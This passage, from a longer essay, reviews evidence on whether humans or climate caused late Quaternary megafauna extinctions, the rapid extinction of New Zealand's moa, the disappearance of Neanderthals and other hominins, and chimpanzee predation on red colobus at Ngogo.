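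Lake mud gives a more continuous record than bones. A fungus that grows on dung leaves spores in the sediment, so a drop in spores suggests fewer large plant-eaters nearby. In eastern North America the spores became scarce about 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before the sudden cold period known as the Younger Dryas. At a site in Australia they declined 41,000 years ago, when the climate was changing little. The records from south-eastern Brazil and one site in the Peruvian Andes are less clear, because the decline there overlapped with a change in climate.

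Traces of DNA in sediment can show which animals were present even where there are no bones. In the Yukon, large animals declined sharply between 21,000 and 14,500 years ago, before their grassland habitat disappeared. Svenning and colleagues treat this as evidence against climate as the cause, but the decline is also hard to attribute to humans, as they do, because the oldest widely accepted campsites in that part of the continent are only about 14,000 years old.

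Kill sites are the most direct evidence. People were killing mammoths in northern Siberia 45,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found butchered remains of many extinct species in the Americas. But *Destructive by nature?*, an essay from December 2025, acknowledges that such sites are rare, though it goes on to assume humans were decisive. In North America they involve only a handful of the thirty or more genera that disappeared, and Australia has none. Researchers once took a cut on a kangaroo bone from Mammoth Cave in Western Australia as a sign of butchery, but *Australia’s First Peoples* (2025) found that someone probably made the cut after the bone had dried or fossilised, perhaps while collecting fossils.

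The last kind of evidence is statistical. In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) compared losses country by country, covering every mammal of 10 kg or more that had disappeared worldwide or from a whole continent. The history of human settlement predicted the severity of the losses much better than the change in climate did. Losses were heavy where modern humans were the first hominins to arrive and lighter where hominins had lived for a very long time. Svenning and colleagues cite several later analyses with similar results, but these are not fully independent, because Svenning and some of his co-authors worked on several of them.

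### The case for climate

Specialists have not agreed on what caused the extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) sorted 360 papers by the main cause they proposed. It found that 23% attributed the extinctions to humans, 23% to climate, and 20% to a combination, while most of the others named no main cause. Ecologists were more likely to blame people, specialists in ice-age environments were more likely to blame climate, and most archaeology papers took no position. Among papers that chose one of the three explanations, the share attributing the extinctions to climate fell from 44% in 2010–2014 to 28% in recent years. Mixed explanations gained most of that share, and the share for humans alone stayed at about 38%.

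Conclusions also vary by region. Nearly all studies of islands attribute the losses to people, as do most global studies, while studies of Eurasia and the Arctic mostly attribute them to climate. Svenning and colleagues argue that this is because the ice-age climate was always changing, so a study of one region over a short period will probably find some change in climate that coincides with a decline. Global studies, however, can hide the history of particular species.

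The argument for climate is most convincing in northern Eurasia. Mammoths and woolly rhinoceroses lived there on a cold, dry grassland that covered much of the continent. As the ice age ended, forest, bog and wet tundra replaced it. People had hunted mammoths for tens of thousands of years without eliminating them, so the change in habitat is the obvious explanation for their loss. In models of where mammoths could live, the suitable area also shrinks. Svenning and colleagues reply that these models rely on the assumption that the animals lived wherever the climate suited them, when hunters may already have driven them out of the better places. Mammoths had also survived earlier warm periods, and some were still alive in mainland Siberia thousands of years after the most recent one began. The climate explanation also fits only a few cold-adapted animals, while most of the 134 species lived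 in temperate or tropical places.

People spread through North America at roughly the same time as the ice sheets melted and the Younger Dryas began, so the effects of people and climate are hard to separate. *Destructive by nature?* cites two recent, sophisticated models that reached opposite conclusions. The timing of the spore decline suggests that people were the cause, and so does evidence from mastodons, extinct relatives of the elephant. Their tusks show that they matured at a younger age during their last thousand years, whereas hungry animals usually mature later. Horses died out in North America but thrived when Europeans brought them back, so the continent had not become unsuitable for them.

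Large animals in South America lived alongside people for longer. Kill sites there span about 10,000 years, so hunters did not wipe the animals out in a few centuries. Those who favour climate as the explanation argue that warming reduced the animals' habitat and made them compete harder for food. Their opponents reply that many of the extinct species could live in several habitats. *Notiomastodon*, a South American relative of the elephant, ate grass in some places and leaves in others, so it should have coped better than most with a change in vegetation. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* (2026) still describes the evidence on the cause as inconclusive.

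Supporters of a climate explanation for Australia cite long droughts, the lack of kill sites, and species with no fossils from the time people were present. Much of the period is also close to the limit of radiocarbon dating. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* analysed 659 fossil ages and found that the losses were unrelated to how dry or variable the climate was. It put the disappearance about 13,500 years after people arrived, with a shorter overlap in some regions. Statistics can't replace missing fossils, however, and *Collagen fingerprinting and sequence analysis provides a molecular phylogeny* (2025) argues that a few securely identified and dated specimens could still shift the evidence toward either a climate or a human cause.

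People have hunted longest in Africa and southern Asia, yet the most large animals survive there. This is a problem for any simple version of the human explanation. The usual answer is that those animals evolved alongside hominins and learned or evolved to avoid them, while animals elsewhere had no experience of them. Svenning and colleagues admit that it is unclear what form this adaptation took.

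People appear to be the main cause of the global pattern. Climate can account for some of the northern losses, but it doesn't explain well why so many large animals in so many climates disappeared in the last glacial cycle and not in earlier ones. The cause is much less certain for particular species, especially in northern Eurasia and Australia. A species can still count as wiped out by people if climate also contributed. If a warming climate confined mammoths to a few refuges and hunters then killed them there, the mammoths would count because they would have lasted longer without the hunters.

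### How a small kill can end a species

One common objection is that scattered bands of hunters could not have killed so many animals. The answer depends on how fast the animals breed. Suppose that a region has 10,000 large animals, that the herd can grow by at most 2% a year when nobody hunts it, and that hunters kill 3% of the animals each year on top of natural deaths. With N₀ for the starting number, g for the growth rate and h for the share killed, the number left after t years is

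N(t) = N₀ × (1 + g − h)^t

Here the herd shrinks by 1% a year. It is down to one animal after t = ln N₀ / −ln(1 + g − h) = 9.21 / 0.01005, or about 916 years. If the hunters had taken 2% a year, one fewer animal for every hundred in the herd, its size would have held steady.

In the first year the hunters kill 300 animals. If 1,000 people live in the region, that is less than a third of an animal each, so they must get most of their food from other sources. That food lets them keep hunting as the big animals become scarce. If they could keep killing 300 a year no matter how few were left, the herd would be gone in 56 years.

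Hunters can cause this result without intending or foreseeing it. If hunting shrinks a herd by 1% a year, the herd is still about three-quarters of its original size after thirty years, and a good or bad season could easily hide each year's loss. Each generation also takes the numbers it grew up with as normal, and by the time the animals are obviously rare, everyone who saw the large herds has been dead for centuries.

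The same hunting would hardly affect rabbits, which can replace a 3% loss within weeks. Small animals may therefore survive hunters who wipe out the large ones, even if the hunters kill both at the same rate. Many real herds can grow faster than 2% a year (elephants can exceed 5% in good conditions), so hunters would have had to kill more of them. But bad luck can wipe out a small herd sooner than the formula predicts.

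Slow losses of this kind would leave few traces. *New evidence of megafaunal bone damage indicates late colonization of Madagascar* found few or no cut marks on the bones of extinct large animals at three sites in the south-west of the island. It concludes that hunting there was at most "imperceptible overkill", the continual killing of small numbers of slow-breeding animals. That is plausible, but it makes the human explanation harder to test, because butchered bones would also be lacking if people had not killed the animals at all. The best evidence therefore comes from a place where people left many butchered bones.

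### The moa of New Zealand

Moa were flightless birds that lived only in New Zealand. There were nine species, the smallest about as big as a turkey and the largest weighing more than 200 kg. They bred slowly, and their only important predator was a giant eagle until Polynesian settlers, the ancestors of the Māori, arrived by canoe. According to the Otago Daily Times article *Moa decline quicker than earlier thought*, researchers used to think the birds survived for at least 500 years after the settlers arrived.

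Better dating has greatly shortened the estimated time between people's arrival in New Zealand and the extinction of the moa. Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction* (2014) reports that a team led by George Perry screened 653 radiocarbon dates on moa remains and kept only the most reliable. To date the arrival of people, the team used 60 dates on the droppings of Pacific rats and on seeds the rats had gnawed, since the rats came with the settlers. People arrived in the mid-thirteenth century, and the last moa died between 1420 and 1470, most likely around 1440–1445. Large and small species died out at about the same time. Moa were close to extinction within 150 years of settlement, and a few small populations survived in remote mountains for about another 50.

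Perry's team also calculated how much hunting this would have taken. They assumed 58,000 moa and 100 settlers whose numbers grew by 1% a year. If each person killed about five birds a year, the moa would have been gone within 200 years. The settlers would have killed 500 birds in the first year, less than 1% of the total, and would have numbered only about 730 after two centuries.

Richard Holdaway and colleagues started from different numbers and also found that very few people were involved. According to Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand’s moa*, they dated the first settlement to after a volcanic eruption in 1314, because the earliest signs of people lie just above its ash. They estimated about 400 founders from the genetics of living Māori, then simulated growth from that number to the roughly 100,000 Māori alive in the mid-eighteenth century. The simulation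 gave a population of fewer than 2,000 in 1400. At the height of the hunting there was about one person per 100 square kilometres, and the moa disappeared within 120 years. The two teams disagree about when people arrived and how many there were, but both conclude that a small population eliminated the birds within two centuries.

Ancient DNA rules out a long decline in moa caused by climate. Mongabay's *Blame humans* (2014) describes a study of DNA from four moa species by Morten Allentoft and colleagues, who found that genetic diversity had been stable for thousands of years before people arrived and that some populations were growing. The extinction was so fast that it left no mark in the birds' DNA. As with the great auk, DNA cannot show exactly what happened at the end.

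In *Was extinction of New Zealand's avian megafauna an unavoidable consequence* (2025), Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues asked whether more careful hunting could have saved the moa. They simulated six species across the landscape and checked the results against the fossil record. People probably took 4–6% of the birds and 2.5–12% of the eggs each year. For the moa to survive, people would have had to take only about 1% of the birds and leave at least half the country unhunted, which Tomlinson and colleagues consider unrealistic. In a University of Adelaide release, *Human settlement key to extinction of New Zealand’s iconic moa* (2025), Tomlinson says the extinctions were probably an "unavoidable consequence" of settlement. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a model, but the low kill rates fit the arithmetic above. According to the release, the extinctions took 100 to 300 years.

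An earlier study of the same birds, *Ecological dynamics of moa extinctions reveal convergent refugia*, found that the last populations probably lived in cold mountains. The habitat was poor, but people reached it last and used it least. Someone who knew only about those populations might wrongly conclude that moa needed a cold climate. Svenning and colleagues suspect the same kind of mistake in some models of mammoths.

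The settlers hunted moa, and their early rubbish heaps contain large amounts of butchered bone and eggshell. They also put pressure on the birds by burning forest and bringing dogs and rats. The case meets all four requirements set out at the start: the difference in intelligence is plain, people caused the loss, all nine species are extinct, and anyone can check the dates.

Māori sayings give some evidence of when people registered that the moa had died out. Wehi, Cox and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis*, studied 657 sayings that mention animals. A Māori linguist on the team dated them from their grammar, vocabulary and references to known people or events. A saying from about 1350–1500 compares a greedy person to a moa's stomach. The earliest sayings about the extinction, such as "Dead as the moa", date from 1500–1650,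 after the last birds had died. This dating is uncertain. In a test, the linguist correctly told sentences by speakers born in the 1870s from modern ones 81% of the time, but dating a short saying from 1500 is harder. The sayings show that the loss became proverbial, but not whether the hunters foresaw it, and nothing suggests that they wanted it.

Other islands have weaker records. *Scientists’ warning*, a review of threats to island species, finds overwhelming evidence that people caused the loss of large animals in Madagascar and on the Pacific islands, but calls the evidence for the Mediterranean and Caribbean still controversial.

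### Hominin brains and East African carnivores

All of these extinctions involve modern humans, so they can't show whether the damage grew as hominins became more intelligent. Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues (2020) investigated this over the past four million years in *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa*. Over that time, the hominin brain grew from less than 500 cubic centimetres to about 1,500, and East Africa lost most of its large carnivores, including sabre-toothed cats, bears and giant otters.

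Faurby and colleagues used 279 fossil finds from 88 carnivore species, only nine of which still live in the region. With a statistical program that allowed for gaps in the fossil record, they estimated how the extinction rate had changed. They then tested which of five factors best matched those changes: temperature, rainfall, water shortage, forest cover or average hominin brain size. The extinction rate had risen sharply among carnivores of 21 kg or more but had not changed among smaller ones. Both brain size and forest cover fitted the rise far better than temperature or rainfall did.

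Hominin brains grew as forests shrank, and each predicts 87% of the variation in the other. Faurby and colleagues therefore could not separate the effects of brain size and forest cover using the fossils alone, so they looked for other evidence. In Africa today, large species make up a smaller share of carnivores where people have more impact on the land. The team applied the present-day effects of climate and forest to past conditions and predicted that this share would have stayed nearly constant, but it fell steadily. Forests also shrank in North America, which had no hominins for nearly all of this time, but the share of large carnivores there rose slightly, from 34–37% to 42–43%.

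Faurby and colleagues conclude that hominins were responsible, probably at first by driving predators off their kills and later by hunting the same prey. They think stealing kills probably came first because the link with brain size seems to go back the full four million years, to before stone tools, though they call the evidence for this weak. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* accepts the link with brain size but argues that early hominins got their meat by hunting.

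The evidence for a link between hominin brain size and carnivore extinctions is fairly thin. The data average about three finds per species, and none of them shows a hominin harming a carnivore. Brain size rose over the whole period, so anything else that rose with it, such as the number of hominins or the quality of their tools, would fit the extinctions about as well. The comparison with modern Africa uses farms, roads and cities as a stand-in for small groups of australopiths. Extinction also explains only part of the decline in diversity. *Temporal Change in Functional Richness and Evenness*, an earlier analysis of East African carnivores, found that new species had also been appearing much less often, which lowers diversity even if nothing kills off the old ones.

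In *The uncertain case for human-driven extinctions prior to Homo sapiens*, Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2020) reviewed and rejected this and similar claims. They argued that the claims rest on flawed analysis and look much weaker when long-term environmental changes are considered. They found "no compelling empirical evidence" that early hominins reduced Africa's wildlife.

Island animals are more vulnerable, so if hominins with smaller brains were already driving carnivores extinct in East Africa, they should have done at least as much damage on the islands they reached. According to the American Museum of Natural History, the first global survey of those islands found little or no good evidence of such damage.

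## Remains and genomes: the disappearance of other human species

The animals described so far were all much less intelligent than the people who met them. One version of the denial is that no species has ever wiped out another nearly as intelligent as itself, and the best test of that claim is what happened to other humans. At least four other hominins lived in Europe and Asia during the past 150,000 years, and all are now extinct.

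Neanderthals, whose ancestors separated from those of modern humans more than half a million years ago, lived from Spain to Siberia. Researchers know the Denisovans, the Neanderthals' closest relatives, mostly from DNA. *Homo floresiensis*, nicknamed the hobbit, stood about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. Archaeologists have only thirteen teeth and small bones of *Homo luzonensis*, from Luzon in the Philippines.

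### When they disappeared

| Species | Latest good evidence | Overlap with modern humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neanderthals | 41,000–39,000 years ago | in Europe, at least 2,600 years and perhaps 7,000 |
| Denisovans | a rib from the Tibetan Plateau, 48,000–32,000 years old | certain, because the two interbred, but of unknown length |
| *H. floresiensis* | bones about 60,000 years old, stone tools about 50,000 | possible but unproven |
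| *H. luzonensis* | bones at least 50,000 years old, perhaps more than 130,000 | unknown |

The date of the Neanderthals' disappearance comes from 40 European sites, according to Azvolinsky's *When the Neanderthals Disappeared*. Some bones have given later dates, but tiny amounts of contamination can shift such dates by thousands of years, according to the anthropology magazine Sapiens. After 40,000 years, less than 1% of the original radiocarbon is left, so if modern carbon makes up just 1% of the sample, the bone will appear nearly 7,000 years too young.

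In *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026), Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues rejected three dates of 39,000 to 36,000 years ago for bones from Goyet, a cave in Belgium. One of the bones probably had varnish in it, and its mitochondrial DNA was identical to that of another Goyet bone about 43,000 years old.

How long Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped depends on the area. The range for Europe in the table comes from Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals*. For France and northern Spain, Universiteit Leiden (2022) reported an estimate of 1,400 to 2,900 years, which researchers calculated from the spacing of known dates, much as others had done for the dodo. In some places the two groups may never have met. *Archaeology* describes a University of Cologne model of Spain and Portugal between 50,000 and 38,000 years ago, and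 in most runs of the model they did not meet.

### Were Neanderthals less intelligent?

Neanderthals had slightly larger brains on average than living people, but they also had heavier bodies. A Neanderthal with a 1,450-gram brain and a 75-kilogram body would have an encephalisation quotient of 6.8, against about 7 for a modern person. Neanderthal body weight is uncertain enough to change the quotient by more than that difference.

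Brain shape differed more. Neanderthal skulls were long and low, while those of living people are rounder. In *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy* (2018), Kochiyama and colleagues fitted scans of modern brains into Neanderthal skulls and estimated that Neanderthals had a proportionally smaller cerebellum. They suggested that this limited Neanderthals' working memory and mental flexibility, because living people with a larger cerebellum tend to do slightly better on tests of those abilities. But a weak correlation among living people is a poor guide to another species. The earliest *Homo sapiens* also had long skulls, so the rounder shape can't be what defines modern human intelligence.

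Genetic evidence comes closer to identifying a mechanism. In *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans than Neanderthals* (2022), Pinson, Xing and colleagues studied a gene whose protein differs by a single amino acid between nearly all living people and Neanderthals. When they put the modern version into the developing brains of mice and ferrets, the animals produced more of a type of stem cell that makes neurons, but the Neanderthal version did not have this effect. Lab-grown human brain tissue edited to carry the Neanderthal version made fewer of these stem cells and fewer neurons. They concluded that modern humans probably produce more neurons in the frontal part of the cortex than Neanderthals did.

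Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri objected in 2023 that some living people carry the supposedly Neanderthal version of the gene. Pinson and colleagues replied that such people are very rare. No one has yet tested whether these carriers think differently, so the experiments show an effect on the growth of brain tissue but not on intelligence. Other genes may also have compensated for this effect in Neanderthals, whose brains were not small.

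Tools and ornaments are more direct evidence of what Neanderthals could do. They made glue from birch bark and hunted large animals with wooden spears. About 176,000 years ago, deep inside Bruniquel Cave in France, they broke off stalagmites and arranged them in rings. *The Vanishing Cousins* (Chagi, 2026) also lists burials, ground ochre and ornaments made from eagle talons. Some archaeologists also credit them with cave paintings in Spain, though others dispute the dates.

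The modern humans who settled Europe left far more ornaments than the Neanderthals did, and later left figurines and flutes. But *Homo sapiens* had existed for more than 200,000 years by then and had made few such things for most of that time. A change in culture or population could therefore explain the difference without any change in the brain.

Neanderthals were clearly close to the human level of intelligence, but nobody has shown that they were less intelligent than modern humans. Tegmark's remark that they fared badly because modern humans were smarter is a guess. It may be right, since a modest advantage in language or planning would leave little trace in bones and stone tools.

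### Violence, disease, climate and inbreeding

There is very little direct evidence that modern humans killed members of other human species. One possible case is a Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq, who had a cut on one rib. Experiments on pig carcasses suggest that a light thrown spear, a weapon archaeologists associate with modern humans, could have caused it.

Somebody also butchered and ate the Neanderthals at Goyet. DNA analysis in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) found that the victims were unrelated women or girls and young males. Chemical traces in the bones suggest that the victims came from outside the area. No evidence identifies the killers as modern humans, and they may have been other Neanderthals.

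Modern humans from Africa could have brought infections to which Neanderthals had no resistance. That would explain a quick disappearance without requiring violence or any difference in intelligence. No Neanderthal remains show signs of an epidemic, but most infections kill without marking bone, so for now this is only a possibility.

The case for climate as a cause covers more species. In *Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change*, Raia and colleagues (2020) estimated which climates each species of *Homo* had lived in and how much suitable land remained over time. Zimmer reports in *Climate Change Helped Drive Homo sapiens' Cousins Extinct* that they used nearly 3,000 archaeological records and found that global cooling was a major cause of the extinctions of *Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals. They thought competition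 with modern humans had made matters worse for the Neanderthals.

If this is right, several human species died out without *Homo sapiens* playing any part. But the objection raised for the large animals also applies to Neanderthals, because they had survived severe cold before. Fotiadou and colleagues found that the area with a suitable climate had shrunk to a low point around 65,000 years ago. Neanderthals seem to have retreated mainly to south-western France, and a single maternal lineage from that time gave rise to almost all later European Neanderthals. They then spread across the continent again. Their next steep decline began about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point around 42,000 years ago, after modern humans had arrived. The timing suggests that modern humans may have played a part, but it rests on mitochondrial DNA alone.

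Small populations can also die out by themselves. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, modelled inbreeding, the difficulty of finding mates when people are scarce, and random runs of deaths or of children of one sex. They concluded that these problems might have been enough to cause the Neanderthals' extinction even if Neanderthals had been identical to modern humans in ability and faced no competition from them. Archaeology's *Models Explore Possible Causes of Neanderthal Extinction* (2019) quotes a researcher who suggested that modern humans might have contributed simply by being there and cutting Neanderthal groups off from one another.

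Bossoms Mesa and colleagues have since weakened the case for inbreeding. They obtained DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France in roughly the last 10,000 years before the species disappeared, including one very complete genome from Goyet. Unlike earlier genomes from Siberia, the Goyet genome shows no sign of recent mating between close relatives. Three measures of harmful mutations were no higher in late Neanderthals than in early ones, and genetic diversity had not fallen.

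*New DNA study of Neanderthals bolsters suspicions of human-driven extinction* (Mediavilla, 2026) treats this as evidence that modern humans drove the Neanderthals extinct. The evidence is only indirect, because ruling out one explanation makes all the others more likely. Bossoms Mesa told ScienceAlert that the results do not exclude "demographic vulnerability". A population can be genetically healthy and still be too small to survive a few bad decades, and a rapid collapse, like the moa's, would leave little trace in its genes.

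### Competition, with and without an advantage

Neanderthals and modern humans hunted many of the same animals. Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues found in *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* that how long the two coexisted depended on how many plant-eating animals the land could support. We would expect this if they were competing for food.

Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, simulated this competition across Eurasia. His equations describe how both populations moved and grew as temperature, rainfall and vegetation changed. The two populations ate the same food, and a small fraction interbred. He switched climate change, interbreeding and competition on and off and compared the outcomes with the archaeological record. Rapid climate shifts mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but could not explain the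 extinction as a whole. The simulated Neanderthals disappeared at a realistic time only when modern humans were considerably better at exploiting scarce food.

In a statement, Timmermann's institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, calls this "the first major extinction caused by our own species". The model does not specify the source of the advantage. The institute suggests better hunting techniques, resistance to disease or higher fertility, and only the first has much to do with intelligence. Timmermann chose the size of the advantage to match the known outcome, so the model shows that competition could have caused the extinction but is not independent evidence that modern humans were superior.

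Other models explain the replacement without assuming that modern humans had any advantage. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, treated the two species as equals and let chance decide which groups died out. In their model, continued migration from Africa was enough for modern humans to eventually replace the Neanderthals.

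Suppose, to simplify, that Europe has room for 100 bands, all of them Neanderthal, and one modern human band takes over a territory. Whenever a band dies out, another splits and fills the gap. If both kinds are equally good at filling gaps, the newcomers' descendants have a 1 in 100 chance of eventually holding every territory. But if new bands keep arriving from Africa, the Neanderthals survive only if every newcomer line dies out. The chance that they survive 500 separate arrivals is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

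If modern bands are r times as likely as Neanderthal bands to fill a gap, a standard result in population genetics gives the chance that one arrival leads to a complete takeover of N territories:

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

With N = 100, a 5% advantage (r = 1.05) raises each arrival's chance of taking over from 1% to 4.8%. Modern humans would probably replace the Neanderthals even with a small disadvantage. With r = 0.98, each arrival has only a 0.3% chance, but after 500 arrivals the chance that modern humans have taken over is about 79%. They succeed because more of them keep arriving from a large population elsewhere. Neanderthals would have had the same benefit if they had been the ones with that outside population.

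Pure chance may be too slow to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance. In this version, a successful takeover between equals lasts on average about 99 times as long as a typical band survives. That is about 5,000 years if bands last 50 years, which fits the overlap in Europe, but about 20,000 if they last 200, which is too long. An advantage would speed up the takeover, so the short overlap is some evidence that modern humans had one, but nobody knows how long Neanderthal bands lasted.

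More detailed recent work also emphasizes numbers. *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal* simulated individual groups in Europe between 55,000 and 30,000 years ago, using estimates of how much food the land produced and how many other predators competed for it. Changes in food supply could not explain the Neanderthals' extinction across the continent. The arrival of modern humans made that extinction more likely even when they had no advantage, and contact between groups contributed most to either species' survival.

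ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026) reports similar conclusions from what appears to be the published version of the study. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) reports that climate rarely drove the Neanderthals to extinction in the simulations unless the incoming population grew large.

Not every model singles out modern humans as the cause of the Neanderthals' extinction. *Exploring Late Pleistocene hominin dispersals, coexistence and extinction with agent-based multi-factor models* found that most migrations out of Africa led to only partial replacement and long coexistence. It attributes the extinction to different causes in different places, including climate, efficiency in using food and birth rates. Most of these models still give modern humans some part in the extinction, and they differ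 mainly on whether modern humans had to be better at anything than Neanderthals.

### Absorption through interbreeding

Neanderthals might also have disappeared without dying out, by having children with modern humans until nobody was recognisably Neanderthal. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, worked out how long this would take. They assumed that small groups of modern humans joined Neanderthal communities at regular intervals, that the source population was effectively unlimited, and that neither species' genes gave any advantage. If newcomers make up a share m of the breeding adults each time, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool after j arrivals is

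(1 − m)^j

If modern human newcomers make up 2% of a Neanderthal population's adults once a century, the Neanderthal share of the gene pool falls to 13% after 10,000 years. Amadei and colleagues counted the replacement as nearly complete when 99% of individuals had inherited the modern version of a gene from both parents, which leaves a Neanderthal share of about 0.5%. Reaching that point takes about 26,000 years at 2% a century. The researchers found that replacement could be nearly complete within 10,000 to 30,000 years if newcomers arrived every 50 to 150 years and made up 0.8% to 8% of the adults each time.

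That is much longer than the usual estimates of overlap in Europe, although the two species had met earlier in western Asia. For the process to finish in 5,000 years, newcomers would have to make up about 10% of the adults every century. The model also implies that late Neanderthals should have had a lot of modern human ancestry. If newcomers made up 2% of the adults every century, 64% of Neanderthal genes would come from modern humans after 5,000 years.

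Bossoms Mesa and colleagues count 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years with usable DNA from the cell nucleus, and none has recent modern human ancestry. But all 13 genomes from modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of those people had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. The difference may have arisen because children of mixed couples grew up mainly in modern human groups, or because only some Neanderthal groups interbred with modern humans.

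Amadei and colleagues suggested that Neanderthals with very little modern human ancestry, such as one from Croatia, came from rare, isolated communities. Newer genomes from Belgium and France also show very little modern human ancestry, which makes that explanation harder to accept.

Interbreeding also seems to have succeeded only rarely. Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, compared simulations with DNA from 715 ancient hunter-gatherers and early farmers. The simulations reproduced the increase in Neanderthal ancestry from south-east to north-west only if fewer than 0.8% of contacts produced fertile offspring. The researchers can't tell whether the two groups mostly avoided each other or their children were often infertile. Their model also assumes that competition removed the Neanderthals,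 so it estimates the amount of interbreeding without testing the cause of the extinction. But such a low rate makes peaceful absorption an unlikely explanation.

People whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals, and different people carry different pieces. If Neanderthals had simply been absorbed into larger groups through interbreeding, with no unusual number of deaths, it would be fair to say that they were never wiped out, since they have billions of living descendants. People who make the second-species argument would then lose one of their favourite examples.

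Most of the evidence suggests that the late Neanderthals died out rather than being absorbed into modern human populations. Popular Archaeology's *A new timeline for Neanderthal interbreeding with modern humans* dates the interbreeding to about 47,000 years ago, several thousand years before the last Neanderthals died. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that the Neanderthal DNA in living people resembles the Neanderthal genome from Croatia more than the one from Goyet, Belgium, so most of the mixing probably happened outside north-western Europe. Most late Neanderthal groups in that region seem to have left few descendants or none. Under the strict definition of extinction, those groups would still count as extinct even though they shared a few distant ancestors with living people.

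### How strong the case is for each species

Modern humans probably contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals. The timing fits, Neanderthals had recovered from earlier cold periods, and in several models they survive longer when modern humans are absent. The case is weaker than the one for the moa, because archaeologists have found no kill sites and the small Neanderthal population might have died out anyway. No one has proven that Neanderthals were less intelligent than modern humans.

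The case is much weaker for Denisovans. People in New Guinea and parts of the Philippines have several percent Denisovan DNA, from more than one Denisovan population, so modern humans met them repeatedly. Modern humans were on the Tibetan Plateau by 40,000 to 30,000 years ago, perhaps while the last known Denisovans still lived there. But the rib is the only late Denisovan bone with a reasonably good date, and that date has a range of 16,000 years. Nobody can yet say whether Denisovans declined before, during or after their contact with modern humans, so the main reason to suspect modern humans is that something similar happened to the Neanderthals.

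*Homo floresiensis* would be a better test of the role of intelligence, since its brain was only about a third the size of a modern one, although it made stone tools. Its most recent bones in Liang Bua, the cave where it lived, are about 60,000 years old, and its most recent tools are about 50,000 years old. The earliest signs of modern humans in the cave date to about 46,000 years ago. Archaeologists had thought that the species survived until as recently as 12,000 years ago, long after modern humans reached the region, but they revised this in 2016 after redating the cave's sediment.

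*Onset of summer aridification and the decline of Homo floresiensis at Liang Bua 61,000 years ago* (Gagan et al., 2025) reconstructs past rainfall from a stalagmite in a nearby cave. Rainfall declined from about 76,000 years ago, and a severe dry period lasted from about 61,000 to 55,000 years ago. *Stegodon*, a small relative of the elephant that *H. floresiensis* hunted, became scarce at the same time. Drought is therefore the better-supported explanation for why *H. floresiensis* left the cave. It may not be why the species died out, since survivors could have followed the water and met modern humans elsewhere on the island. Modern humans may have been in the region early enough, since a hand stencil near Sulawesi, to the north, is at least 67,800 years old. But no site has evidence of the two species together, and the case that modern humans caused the extinction is weak.

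There is hardly any evidence that modern humans wiped out *Homo luzonensis*. Its discoverers dated the bones to between 50,000 and 67,000 years ago, but a later study raised their minimum age to about 134,000 years, long before any known modern humans in the Philippines. The bones show that the species was alive at that time, but not when it died out. Researchers also can't estimate its brain size because no skull has been found.

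## Field studies: what other animals have done to each other

In all the cases so far, the suspected killers have been modern humans or other hominins. Richards and colleagues wrote that they knew of no example outside humans. Field biologists have not found a clear case either of a wild animal reaching a less intelligent species without human help and wiping it out. They have found a few cases that came close, and many more extinctions caused by animals that people had brought to a new place.

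### Chimpanzees and red colobus at Ngogo

Ngogo is a forest area in the middle of Kibale National Park in western Uganda. Its chimpanzee community, the largest known, grew to about 200 members, compared with about 50 in a typical community, according to Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* (2026). Chimpanzees eat mostly fruit but also hunt, and their favourite prey is the red colobus, a leaf-eating monkey. The Ngogo chimpanzees usually hunt successfully and often kill several monkeys at once. Aronsen, Beuerlein and colleagues (2015), in *Redtail and red colobus monkeys show intersite urinary cortisol concentration variation*, cite a seven-month period in which the chimpanzees killed as many as 188 monkeys.

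Researchers have counted the monkeys at Ngogo since 1975 by walking the same route and noting every group they see. Lwanga, Struhsaker and colleagues (2011) compared these counts in *Primate Population Dynamics Over 32.9 Years at Ngogo, Kibale National Park, Uganda*, and estimated that red colobus had declined by about 89%. Over the same period, observers met chimpanzees more and more often. Lwanga and colleagues concluded that hunting by chimpanzees was the main cause of the decline. They thought this was the first documented case of one nonhuman primate reducing the population of another by preying on it.

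They also considered disease and competition with other monkeys, and judged both minor. A change in the forest is another possible explanation, since the leaves in Kibale have become less nutritious, but black-and-white colobus, which also live mainly on leaves, became more common along the same path. Aronsen and colleagues compared Ngogo with Mainaro, on the edge of the park, where farmers had encroached on the forest until the early 1990s. Observers saw 0.29 groups of red colobus per kilometre at Mainaro and only 0.06 at Ngogo, although Ngogo has more old forest.

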